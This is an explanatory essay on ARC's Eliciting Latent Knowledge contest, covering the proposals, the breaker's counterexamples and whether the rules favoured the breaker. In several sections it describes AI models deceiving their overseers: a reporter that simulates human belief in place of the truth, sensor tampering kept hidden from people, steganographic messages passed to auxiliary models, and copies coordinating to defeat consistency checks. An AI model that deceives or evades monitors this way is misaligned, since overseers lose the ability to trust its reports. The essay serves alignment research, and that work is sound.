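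One recipient of an early prize disputed this in the comments under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. The commenter argued that a second AI could write instructions for building each sensor, and the predictor could then forecast what happens when people follow them, rather than what happens when a sensor appears by magic. The commenter could not think of any army of tiny machines that a suitable tiny sensor would miss, and asked for a specific example. This is a sensible engineering argument, but Christiano's post puts the burden on the builder to prove that undetectable tampering is impossible, and failing to think of an example does not prove that.

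People could also investigate afterwards. If the owner wrongly believes that the diamond is safe, another AI could design an experiment to show that it isn't, perhaps by talking the owner through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. Such an experiment needs actuators to carry it out and sensors to record the result, and the breaker supposes that the SmartVault AI has irreparably corrupted one or the other. The builder might insist on using the same sensors and actuators as the AI, which it presumably can't ruin without disabling itself. Christiano answers that the AI may by then be acting through other tools or through copies of itself. It could also keep a sensor useful to itself while making the output look innocent to people, for example by hiding information in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video.

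An AI asked to reveal tampering could also do its own tampering and present the result as evidence. If it can do this in any state, the evidence is useless. The builder might therefore call a state suspicious only if a short sequence of actions exposes a problem, hoping that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Christiano supposes that after an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering, undoing it takes N steps. If the AI spent 200 steps on tampering, revealing the problem takes 10. If it spent 2,100, revealing the problem takes 200, while someone could tamper with an untouched vault in little more than 100, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than an untouched one.

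The last of these proposals is to be suspicious of any plan that closely resembles a visibly bad one. To make a camera show a false picture, the AI may have to specify the picture at some point. A slightly different plan might specify something physically impossible, and people would see at once that the picture was false. The breaker replies that covert tampering may be brittle, so that any small change to the plan leads to no tampering.

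In Christiano's extreme example, the AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. The AI then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. Anyone who altered action 34,279 to get a visibly false picture would trigger the device and see only an AI that had stopped moving. Chaotic effects in the environment could have a similar result, because a different action at step 17 might change which actions are feasible at step 140.

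Christiano claimed only that these failures are possible. He thought it would be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate how likely they are, but wrote that this was "definitely not what I'm doing here". He also accepted that both hopes might hold in practice. The owner of a real SmartVault would still have good reason to install the extra cameras.

### The contest

ARC ran the game as a contest in January and February 2022. A proposal won a prize, even without solving ELK, if it handled every counterexample that ARC had described so far. To defeat such a proposal, the breaker would have to assume something new about the test case.

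*Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features of the world that a strategy had to cope with. Most come from the report's own rounds, and others match the discussion of sensors and experiments. Tampering may look innocent to people throughout, be impossible to discover afterwards, and not recognisably resemble tampering that people can detect. An entrant could also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other.

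The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle. ARC warned entrants that the breaker would often suppose a model that chooses its outputs to minimise the loss the builder had specified. It also suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, so it set a higher bar for proposals based only on a model's behaviour.

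ARC did not hold every objection against entrants. One commenter described an AI that notices the consistency checks and leaves hints in its environment for the other copies of itself. ARC replied that this was an important family of counterexamples but that entrants did not have to deal with it. A proposal would definitely earn $50,000 if this were the only counterexample ARC could find.

ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met the basic standard. The top prize, $50,000, was for a proposal that ARC had not considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples and other useful contributions.

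ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. ARC moved the final deadline from 10 to 15 February and published the totals in March in *ELK prize results*. It received 197 proposals. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

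ARC did not publish all the submissions, but it described families of proposals that covered about 90 per cent of them. In ARC's judgement, every prize-winner beat all the counterexamples on the published list and lost only to one that went beyond it. The families therefore differ in how much more the breaker had to assume to defeat them.

### Reporters that are useful to another AI

Sixteen of the 29 entries on ARC's list of winners belong to one family. A simpler idea, which earned only honourable mentions, helps to explain that family. The human simulator always gives the same answers about identical footage and the direct translator does not, so the builder could reward reporters whose answers vary more. In the counterexample, the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would think possible after seeing the footage.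 Its answers then vary a great deal without tracking what happened. ARC regarded this counterexample as one it had already listed.

Random answers are not very useful, so the winning proposals reward the reporter for answers that help an auxiliary model perform some task. Most often the task was to guess the predictor's internal values. In other versions it was to predict later observations, or to tamper with sensors or defend them. The strategy is most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computation, because the model may then be unable to work back from a randomly chosen world to the state that produced it.

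The breaker replies with steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter can vary the wording and syntax of its answers, and so pass a lot of information to the auxiliary model without changing what the answers mean to a person. It can also use questions that people are unable to settle. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten such yes-or-no questions, and that the true answer to each is independently "no" 95 per cent of the time. The average information in one answer, measured in bits, is

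H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a "yes". With p = 0.05 this is about 0.29, so ten honest answers carry about 2.9 bits. If the reporter instead uses a code in which "yes" and "no" are equally common, ten answers carry 10 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth can then be more useful to the auxiliary model than an honest one.

ARC thought channels like these are essentially always available, so it did not count them as a substantive additional assumption. A proposal that they could defeat therefore got only an honourable mention. One entrant in this family agreed in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* that hidden information in readable speech was the proposal's biggest flaw.

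The prize-winning versions tried to close the channels. Some removed any information that did not affect an answer's meaning, or asked only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent, which stops a reporter from making up each answer separately and could make the hidden code much harder to compute.

To get around this, the reporter has to hide its message in the choice of an entire world that is consistent and believable to a person. This may not be tractable in general, so the breaker supposes a case where it is. ARC's extreme example is the dark side of the Moon, where the reporter can invent almost anything without contradicting its other answers. The builder could avoid questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but tampering gives the reporter similar freedom inside the vault. If a person suspects that the camera's picture is false,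 many stories about what is in the room fit the footage. The reporter can even use its answer about whether anyone tampered as part of the code. ARC called the breaker's supposition "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and gave these proposals prizes for that reason.

### Reporters that change their answers gradually

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award of the first round, and is the only winner ARC lists for proposing a continuous reporter. In ARC's illustration, a robber steals the diamond while putting up a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. He tries repeatedly, putting the screen up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames.

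Hardly anything changes in the room between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives very similar answers about both. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts, then that it is there in the tenth. Its answers can jump like this because it infers the state of the world from observations, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous. The builder therefore looks for pairs of cases where the predictor's internal values are close, and penalises the reporter if its answers about the two cases are very different.

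This works only if small changes in the predictor's internal values correspond to small changes in the world. The breaker supposes a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse the facts described. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly whenever a "not" appears, so a human simulator can easily be the smoother of the two.

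The builder could try to train the predictor to use a more continuous representation. Such a representation may not always exist, and the properties that would enforce continuity can themselves be discontinuous. For example, a continuous change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later, perhaps because it now just clears an obstacle that it used to hit. ARC did not say how plausible it found a predictor of this kind. It left open that someone might define continuity in a way that favours the direct translator, but it had neither seen nor found such a definition.

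### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize, as did an anonymous entrant called P, for a strategy that limits what the reporter can see. The strategy adds a model that compresses the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The compressed version must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions. It must also either be as small as possible or contain too little information for another model to reconstruct the camera footage. Without the footage, it should be hard for the reporter to work out what a person would believe, so honest answers might be the best it can give.

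The breaker moves the human simulation into the compressor, which reads the full state and so can still predict the footage and work out what a person would believe after watching it. The compressor estimates how probable the person would find each possible combination of answers to S. It then encodes a combination with the most efficient code for those probabilities, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a combination of probability p. The compressor copies every human mistake, but it passes the builder's test because nobody can use Z to predict anything that doesn't follow from the answers. Its Z can even be smaller than an honest strategy's, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person.

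ARC had real doubts about whether this strategy is computationally feasible. The most naive version has to go through every possible world, and even if S contained only 40 yes-or-no questions, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations of answers, or about 1.1 trillion. In some settings, tricks can approximate the best code with little computation, but the breaker has to assume that one of those settings applies, which ARC counted as a further pessimistic assumption. ARC also conceded that the strategy "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In practice, it expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. The breaker therefore won this round with a story that ARC did not expect to hold throughout.

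### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to develop the reporter along with the predictor. They train a series of predictors, M₁ to M_N, each a little more complex than the last, and a matching series of reporters, R₁ to R_N. They penalise the difference between each reporter and the next, rather than the complexity of the final reporter. Direct translation may well be the simplest method for a very simple predictor, so R₁ has a good chance of being honest. Each later reporter should then need less change to stay honest than to switch to simulating a human.

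An invented example shows how this avoids the counterexample to the complexity penalty. Suppose that an honest reporter needs 5 units of change at each step, while switching to the human simulator takes 100. After 80 steps, the honest reporter has changed by 400 units and is far more complex than the human simulator, but staying honest was the smaller change at every step. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar optimistic view, that if developers make a system honest early in training, it will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a larger update.

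The breaker needs a step where the honest update is large, so the breaker supposes that the predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for instance, one method might track individual cells and another might track moving patterns of cells, with no obvious method in between. The predictor can introduce the new method gradually by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one very little weight at first. But the honest reporter needs a complete translator for the new method, however small its weight. If that translator takes 400 units and a human simulator takes 100, training adds the human simulator. The result would probably be a mixed reporter, which is honest about what the predictor works out by the old method and simulates a human for the rest.

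A builder might hope that the predictor contains its own translator between the two methods, so that it can simulate important regions in detail, and that the reporter could use this translator too. ARC replied that the breaker was already assuming a world in which translation is more complex than either method. In such a world, it seemed "easy to further assume" that the predictor would do better by improving the new method than by learning to translate. ARC didn't have the kind of doubts about this reply that it had about compression. But the breaker must assume both that predictors have sharply distinct methods and that connecting those methods isn't worthwhile for them.

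### Obfuscation and the remaining families

Several entrants tried to recognise the human simulator by the model of human reasoning inside it, which should help another AI predict human behaviour. The builder penalises reporters that help with such predictions, or that would need only small changes to predict humans well.

The breaker answers with a human simulator deliberately obfuscated so that nobody can adapt it to another task. The extreme form is indistinguishability obfuscation, which would leave a program that people can run but can't usefully take apart. According to ARC, cryptographers widely considered this technique plausible, but much simpler obfuscation would be enough to defeat the proposals it received. The obfuscated simulator can still be simpler and faster than the direct translator if the original was much simpler and faster, an assumption ARC did not separately assess.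 This family of proposals is not among those that won prizes. The same reply defeated two attempts to strengthen the report's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors.

One entrant who did not win independently reached a similar counterexample. The entrant's proposal deliberately trained one reporter to be a human simulator, then penalised the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation or reading the same parts of the predictor. The entrant pointed out in the contest's comments that a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by wasting some computation and reading a few irrelevant parts.

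Six of the listed entries penalised the reporter for reading too many of the predictor's internal values. If the reporter can choose which values to read, the breaker uses the report's story in which tampering comes before the theft. In that story, it may take fewer values to learn what a person will believe than to learn what is true. If the builder fixes the values in advance, the breaker supposes a predictor that stores its knowledge in unpredictable places, where even an honest reporter can't find what it needs. A third version shows each reporter a random selection of values, in the hope that some selections allow translation but not simulation. This fails if human simulators need far fewer values than translators do, because nearly every selection large enough for translation is then also large enough for simulation.

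Abram Demski's winning proposal used the reporter to alter the predictor. The builder makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, reruns everything that depends on the change, and asks people whether the new set of answers is plausible. The breaker describes a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a human who is imagining that. Altering the signal is a very small change, so the builder's search selects it, and the resulting answers are plausible. ARC did not rate how likely this reporter would be.

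In another strategy, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. An accurate description of the situation would let this helper do useful work, but a false one might be more useful to the predictor. If the predictor needed the result of some calculation, it could describe an imaginary room where a computer in the corner is running that calculation and the output is very important to what happens next. The helper would then spend its effort on the calculation, and its picture of the room would have almost no connection with reality.

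ARC dealt with other ideas more briefly:

| Proposal | The breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train on the judgements of more and more careful evaluators, and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth | The reporter may imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, who still misses some tampering |
| Train in realistic simulations where the builder knows the truth | Simulations that are close enough to reality are prohibitively hard to build, and honesty may not carry over from cruder ones |
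| Remove random parts of the input | A modified human simulator makes its best guess about what the person saw |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the video | The human simulator's answers help more, because they fit the person's own model of the world |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | This helps only if some are already honest, and human simulators may benefit more from the test |

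Some proposals broke the limit on extra computation, so ARC didn't need a new story to defeat them. One entrant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise. A reply in the contest's comments said this could make the predictor much worse at predicting, and so uncompetitive. The entrant asked why the same objection didn't apply to every regulariser, since they all push training towards a slower reporter. The answer was that training the reporter might take about 10 per cent as much computation as training the predictor. Doubling that would only raise it to 20 per cent, whereas a restriction on the predictor affects the part of the system that takes the most computation.

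### How ARC judged the entries

ARC wrote the counterexamples and also decided which were new, which was not always easy. When a proposal penalised a reporter for reading values that would let another model reconstruct the footage, the breaker's reply had the same structure as a counterexample in the report but was technically different. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such a proposal deserved a prize. It avoided most of these decisions because the entries usually also contained something that needed a more complex counterexample.

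ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. It assumed it had made plenty of mistakes but did not plan to correct them, for lack of time. It also warned that many interesting ideas had received nothing, so the lack of a prize did not consistently signal a proposal's value. The awards are therefore only a rough guide to which strategies came closest.

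The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. When it announced the contest, it had said that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible strategies. The convergence could mean that the space of natural ideas is smaller than ARC had thought. It could also have happened because the entrants all started with a report full of worked examples, a list of counterexamples to get around, and ARC's advice to look inside the model and not only at its behaviour.

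## Did the rules guarantee that the breaker would win?

ARC wrote the rules of the game, played the breaker and decided who had won each round. The breaker won them all, so it is natural to suspect that no builder could have done better. The builder has to cover every case that the rules allow. The breaker needs only one case in which the strategy fails, and that case need only be possible. Writing S for a strategy and C for a case, the two players are trying to establish opposite claims:

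Builder: there is an S such that, for every C, S works in C

Breaker: for every S, there is a C such that S fails in C

This imbalance doesn't guarantee that the breaker wins. Any claim about all cases has the same imbalance, and mathematicians often prove such claims. If some strategy works in every case the rules allow, a breaker who obeys the rules can't beat it. The suspicion therefore has to be about which cases the breaker could use. Perhaps the rules allow so many that every strategy fails in at least one, including strategies that would work in any world we have reason to expect. Or perhaps the rules are reasonable, but ARC, as referee, let the breaker use cases that violated them.

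The imbalance does affect the record. A commenter under *My research methodology* compared Christiano's method with a technique for generating programs automatically. The computer keeps a list of test cases and finds a program that handles all of them. It then looks for a new case that the program gets wrong, adds it to the list and starts again, stopping only when it can't find another case. ELK works the same way, so until the builder wins, the record contains only losses, whether the builder is one round from winning or will never win.

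### How plausible must a story be?

In the same comments, Rohin Shah, who had liked the method from the start, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough that he should go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

Shah was thinking of an early objection to iterated amplification, that it would struggle to translate between two languages if everyone involved knew only one of them. The failure story that later led Christiano to work on a different algorithm seemed to Shah to be mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, but until about the middle of 2017 he had still thought that something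 like it might work without too many big changes. So in practice, a failure story could meet the standard without making him give up on the approach.

A summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, and posted in the same discussion, led to a harder question. Its writer offered a failure story that fits any training strategy:

1. Developers train a model to do some task.
2. They fail to consider some circumstance.
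3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in this one.
4. The circumstance arises, and the model does something unsafe.

This story is consistent with what we know about the world. If it counted as a counterexample, the breaker would win before the builder proposed anything.

Christiano did not accept it as it stood. He wanted to know what about the rule of thumb and the circumstance would make the model do harm. He considers a story plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all its details. He can't fill in everything, because a model might have a billion parameters, so he fills in some of the details. If they contradict each other, he goes back and tries something else. Otherwise, he judges whether the rest could be filled in too. He agreed that this involves discretion. The summary's writer didn't object to the method but didn't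 expect to be able to reproduce Christiano's judgements.

Taken literally, then, the bar would have guaranteed that the breaker won. In practice it didn't, because Christiano demanded more detail than his one-line answer to Shah suggests, though he had no written rule for how much. The four-step story describes none of the three things that the 2021 report's stricter rules require from the breaker: a predictor, the correct reporter for that predictor, and a bad reporter that scores at least as well in training.

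Another commenter proposed a scale of five attitudes towards safety:

| Attitude | What it takes to satisfy the developers |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | They can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case alignment | They try hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | They try hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
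| Ordinary paranoia | They try hard and can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | They can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter placed Christiano at worst-case alignment, but pointed out that this depends on the meaning of "plausible". A loose meaning turns his method into ordinary paranoia, and a strict one turns it into typical-case alignment. Christiano said he saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time, until it was obviously completely implausible. He saw the security mindset as the same method with a later stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone reached that point.

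By this scale, ARC's defence of its Bayes-net test case is ordinary paranoia, since ARC required a strategy to handle anything logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. The difference could change who wins. One commenter on the contest imagined a theorem showing that a training method produces a bad reporter only with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. People could train models this way until the end of the universe and never expect to see a failure. The method would still fail the standard of ordinary paranoia, because a bad reporter remains possible. But that failure would be about as implausible as anything can be, so the builder ought to win by Christiano's own description of his aim.

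### Who has to prove what?

If a story counts until someone proves it implausible, the builder also bears the burden of proof. An exchange during the contest shows how heavy that burden can be. An entrant suggested training the reporter first with an evaluator who is easy to fool, and punishing it whenever it says what this evaluator would believe instead of the truth. Slightly better evaluators would then take over one by one. A normal human might be evaluator number 100, and the entrant hoped that training with only the first ten would teach the reporter never to deceive anybody.

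The breaker answered that the reporter might learn to say what evaluator 100 would believe. The entrant asked how it could learn this without encountering evaluator 100. The reply was that in the worst-case game, the breaker can simply suppose that the reporter has this ability, because training happened to find it more easily than direct translation. In the reply's analogy, training pulls programs at random out of a giant barrel, throws back any that don't score perfectly, and keeps the first one that does. If that program is a human simulator, the strategy has failed. Gradient descent isn't really like this, but the builder has to give a convincing argument that it won't find the bad program. The entrant's point also applies to the direct translator, since nobody can show the reporter how to translate either.

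The barrel shows that an honest reporter must get a perfect score and every dishonest reporter must get a worse one. The later theorem by Friedl and colleagues implies that the builder can't guarantee this by looking only at the reporter's answers. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker was therefore guaranteed to win the rounds with the baseline and the three strategies that only improved the data. That guarantee doesn't extend to the rounds in which the builder used regularisers, because these also penalise how a reporter arrives at its answers.

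ARC's role as referee is a separate worry. ARC warned entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its discretion. It had no obvious wish to see builders lose. It was paying for strategies that got past its list of counterexamples, and in *My research methodology* Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, which he thought high enough to gamble on. But because ARC also played the breaker, it could still misjudge a failure story without meaning to.

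A dispute about consistency checks shows how this could matter. In that round, the bad reporter uses an intermediate model, far smaller than the predictor, to find the human model's errors. A reader asked why such a small model should be able to find most of them. If the SmartVault used a hack that only the predictor understood, the intermediate model would miss the suspicious correlations the hack caused. The bad reporter would then fail the check, and a large enough penalty would favour the direct translator.

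ARC replied that the predictor probably isn't that much better at predicting than the intermediate model. It also expected the largest suspicious correlations to occur where the predictor and the humans disagree most, and said that even the intermediate model is likely to disagree with the humans there. The reader then asked whether the breaker could answer a check that always gave the direct translator the lowest expected penalty. ARC suspected that it could extend the counterexample, but said this wasn't clear and that it would be excited to see such a check.

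An independent referee might have called that round unfinished. Under its burden of proof, ARC counted it as a win for the breaker because nobody had shown that the story was impossible. But ARC was open about its uncertainty, and a reader who thinks the builder should have won can see which step to dispute.

### What was the breaker not allowed to do?

The rules limited which failures the breaker could use. The three conditions on a counterexample required a clearly false answer that the model understood and knew to be false. Each test case also had to contain a correct reporter. A commenter asked whether the problem was that the AI might lack the concept of a diamond. ARC replied that it always assumes a true translation exists between the AI's picture of the world and ours, at least for straightforward questions, and that the AI could find it fairly easily with the right incentive. If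 an AI discovered new physics and thought in terms of strings in a four-dimensional space, those strings would still make up a universe with tables and apples. Human physicists make a similar translation between quantum mechanics and everyday objects.

This removes the easiest way to make ELK impossible. The breaker can't suppose that the truth can't be expressed in human terms, or that the AI can't find it. The breaker has to describe a case where an honest reporter is available but training still produces a dishonest one.

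The breaker also could not win by exploiting a misunderstanding. One commenter imagined two worlds in which people use the same words differently. In one, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" mean to ask whether the diamond is there, and in the other they mean to ask whether the speaker believes it is. Nobody in either world can construct a training case where the two meanings would give different answers, so the training data are identical. ARC replied that it would like the reporter to answer correctly in both worlds, but that a failure would be too ambiguous to count if the AI might not have known what the question meant.

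*My research methodology* also treats a failure story as implausible if it relies on the model being too weak, for instance to speak ordinary language or to understand roughly what people want. If Christiano runs out of ideas for algorithms, he can look for an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, and throw out every story that violates it. One commenter thought that alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add such assumptions. Adding them lets the builder narrow the set of cases, although ARC still decides which assumptions are reasonable.

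The best evidence that these limits constrained the breaker at least somewhat is a story that failed. Before the 2021 report, Christiano tried to find a failure of imitative generalisation, the search for a better human model of the world. In his story, the AI learns an extremely low-level model made of atoms. It predicts people and other large things by simulating their atoms, and it can easily look at a computer's simulated atoms to read the data it must predict. It learns nothing else about how atoms correspond to familiar objects.

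The search gives each model a score that we can write as

score = log P(model) + log P(data | model)

If someone adds a dictionary that defines which arrangements of atoms are diamonds, the first term falls, because a model with more claims is less probable. The second term stays the same, because the model of the atoms already predicts the data as well as possible. The search therefore leaves the dictionary out, and people get a model that predicts their videos but has no definition of a diamond.

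Christiano then noticed that the story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is itself part of the world, so it would have to simulate its own atoms in detail, which is impossible. He could repair the story by having the AI reason about some parts of the world in a rougher, high-level way. Its concepts for those parts could be lower-level than ours or, more realistically, simpler but alien. A dictionary between those concepts and ours would still reduce the score. After more thought, Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen in reality.

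A commenter was still puzzled about why this would be dangerous, since people would surely notice that they couldn't learn anything from their new model about the things they care about, and would send the AI back to search again. Searching again would probably prevent the deception, but it would leave them without a usable model, and Christiano also rules out uncompetitive strategies.

This episode supports both sides. A breaker's story has to be consistent with logic and physics, and a specific story can fail that test. But the repair took little effort, and the new story was vaguer, which gave a critic less to check. If the breaker can always retreat to a vaguer version, finding a contradiction only delays the builder's loss. Christiano accepted that further detail might reveal more contradictions.

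### Would the builder win an easier game?

One way to test whether the rules guaranteed the breaker's win is to make the game easier and see whether the builder starts to win. The simplest rule to remove is the limit on computation. One commenter on the contest asked whether ARC thought ELK was solved if the builder could use unlimited computation. The commenter suspected that the problem was still open, but saw a candidate solution in the strategy of using AI assistants to extend human understanding, which had lost only because it might need too much computation.

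ARC guessed that this strategy would still fail, or at least need a lot more work, although the counterexamples became stranger and less obvious. The training data would still be finite, and ARC had no scheme for collecting them. People might also never work out all the relevant science, even with unlimited time and an idealised arrangement in which each person could consult copies of themselves, who could consult further copies. If the arrangement did work, ARC expected that reasoning processes with goals of their own would probably arise inside it and take over, and it wasn't sure how to prevent this without some limit on resources. ARC called these counterexamples a bit of a mess and wanted sharper ones.

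Another commenter asked for a strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK if not for an unacceptable loss of capability. ARC's example was to train the model to predict what humans would predict instead of what will actually happen, and to use science and debate to improve the human predictions. This works by removing the latent knowledge, because the model is no longer trained to learn anything that its overseers don't know. For a model that goes beyond human understanding, ARC knew of no strategy that would work even with an enormous amount of computation. It thought that finding one would be major progress and probably most of the way to a solution.

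So the builder can win when the predictor knows nothing that people don't, but it had no known winning strategy when the predictor was superhuman and computation was unlimited. Removing the limit on computation would therefore not have ended the losses. However, this comparison can't show whether the low bar for plausibility made the builder lose, because ARC judged the game with unlimited computation by the same bar. If the bar was the cause, we would expect the builder to lose that game too.

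### Worst-case games that builders have won

A game with the same form but a different subject tests the suspicion better. Suppose a builder has to sort any list of 1,000 numbers and a breaker chooses the list. The builder first proposes insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and moves each back past every larger number before it. The breaker supplies a list in reverse order, which takes 499,500 comparisons to sort. The builder then proposes merge sort, which repeatedly splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. This takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons for any list. The breaker still needs only one bad list, however improbable, but no such list exists for merge sort.

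Much of the theory of algorithms consists of games like this. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that theorists often begin, as he does, with a vague hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by only two links. They tell a story about how an algorithm would fail on it, then look for a fix. They could write out the whole network if anyone doubted the story, but nobody can write out every detail of a story about the world. Christiano calls this a real and big difference from traditional theory, but he thinks it is usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole network either.

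Cryptography is closer to ELK because its founders had to work out what counted as a failure. Christiano describes their early method as telling a story about how somebody learns something about your secret. These stories only gradually gave way to precise definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that someone who sees the encrypted message can't feasibly learn anything about its contents that they couldn't have learned without it. Researchers studying zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

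Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made him. He also asked what Christiano would do if proofs of alignment were infeasible, or if nobody could be confident in the proofs' definitions and assumptions. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases in which experts' analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the attacks succeed mostly because people don't give security enough priority. He expected that even a layperson with a background in theory, such as himself, could quickly find attacks that a system's security proof did not rule out. He suggested testing this on SSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew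 of a material weakness in its proof. He also doubted the comparison itself, because cryptographers defend against an adversary who already exists, while alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating one.

Christiano meant this as a reason not to despair, but it also gives some support to the suspicion. If an informed outsider can nearly always find an attack that a security proof doesn't cover, a breaker who could use any possible attack would beat the real systems too. Cryptographers can win because they define what the attacker can see and do, and a proof has to cover only that. ELK has no such definition. Christiano concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise" about which stories are plausible and what an algorithm may assume about reality. He believes there is a precise problem behind it, and says very few people have yet tried to find it. Until someone finds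 it, a builder can have a strategy that nobody knows how to break, but can't prove that no admissible story would break it.

The breaker hasn't completed its task either. One commenter quoted advice from Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing. When she and her colleagues want to prove that a task is impossible, they switch between working on the proof and working on an algorithm for the task when they get stuck. Working only on the proof is risky because the task may turn out to be possible.

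Christiano also alternates between the two sides, but a typical story from the breaker doesn't have to cover every algorithm, as Lynch's impossibility proof does. When he runs out of algorithms, he plans to attempt a counterpart to Lynch's proof by combining the separate failure stories into one that explains why alignment might be impossible. If he instead found an algorithm with no known failure story, he would try to explain why no such story could exist. He thinks it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem in theoretical computer science or to understand why it can't be solved. In early 2022, ARC had done neither for ELK.

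### How much does a run of losses tell us?

Suppose that the prior probability that ELK is solvable in the worst case is p. If it isn't solvable, assume that the breaker always wins. If it is, let q be the probability that the breaker would still have won every round played by early 2022. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(solvable | the breaker won every round) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Christiano's estimates ranged from 25 to 50 per cent. They were partly about whether people could find a solution, and not only about whether one exists, but they give a reasonable range of priors for an illustration:

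| Chance that the breaker wins every round if ELK is solvable (q) | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 47% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% | 3% |

The suspicion that the rules guaranteed the breaker's win amounts to saying that q is 100 per cent. In that case the posterior equals the prior, and the losses aren't evidence about whether ELK is solvable. Someone who holds this suspicion can't also treat the losses as evidence that ELK is impossible.

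The value of q is a matter of judgement, but it is probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50. Only a few people had worked on the problem before the contest, the contest lasted less than two months, and most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Christiano thought that worst-case alignment could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question has been open for half a century, so a few months of failure would be normal even for a problem that has a solution. If q is 90 per cent, an even prior falls only to 47 per cent.

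Counting each defeat separately would overstate the evidence that ELK is impossible. The report has nine strategies, including the baseline. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of losing even though ELK is solvable, the chance q that all nine would lose is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, and an even prior that ELK is solvable would fall to 28 per cent. The same calculation for the contest's 197 proposals would make q about one in a billion, so a contest that lasted a few weeks would make ELK look almost certainly impossible.

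The defeats are related, so the correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first strategy loses by the chance that the second loses given that the first did, and so on. The breaker beat the penalty on complexity with a story in which translation gets harder as the predictor grows. Once we know that the breaker can use this story, we should be much less surprised that it could adapt the story to the other four penalties. If the first strategy had a 90 per cent chance of losing and each of the other eight had a 99 per cent chance given the earlier losses, q would be 0.9 × 0.99⁸, or about 83 per cent. An even prior would then fall to 45 per cent, instead of the 28 per cent we get by treating the defeats as independent.

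The same applies to the contest, where many entrants had similar ideas. The breaker needed a new assumption for each prize-winning family, so these families add a handful of further tests at most. Even these tests aren't fully independent, because one referee judged them all by the same standard.

A single result could overturn several defeats that share a counterexample, so the number of wins doesn't show how easily they could be undone. If someone showed that translation stops getting harder once the predictor reaches a certain size, the breaker would lose its reply to the penalty on complexity and would have to rework its replies to the other penalties.

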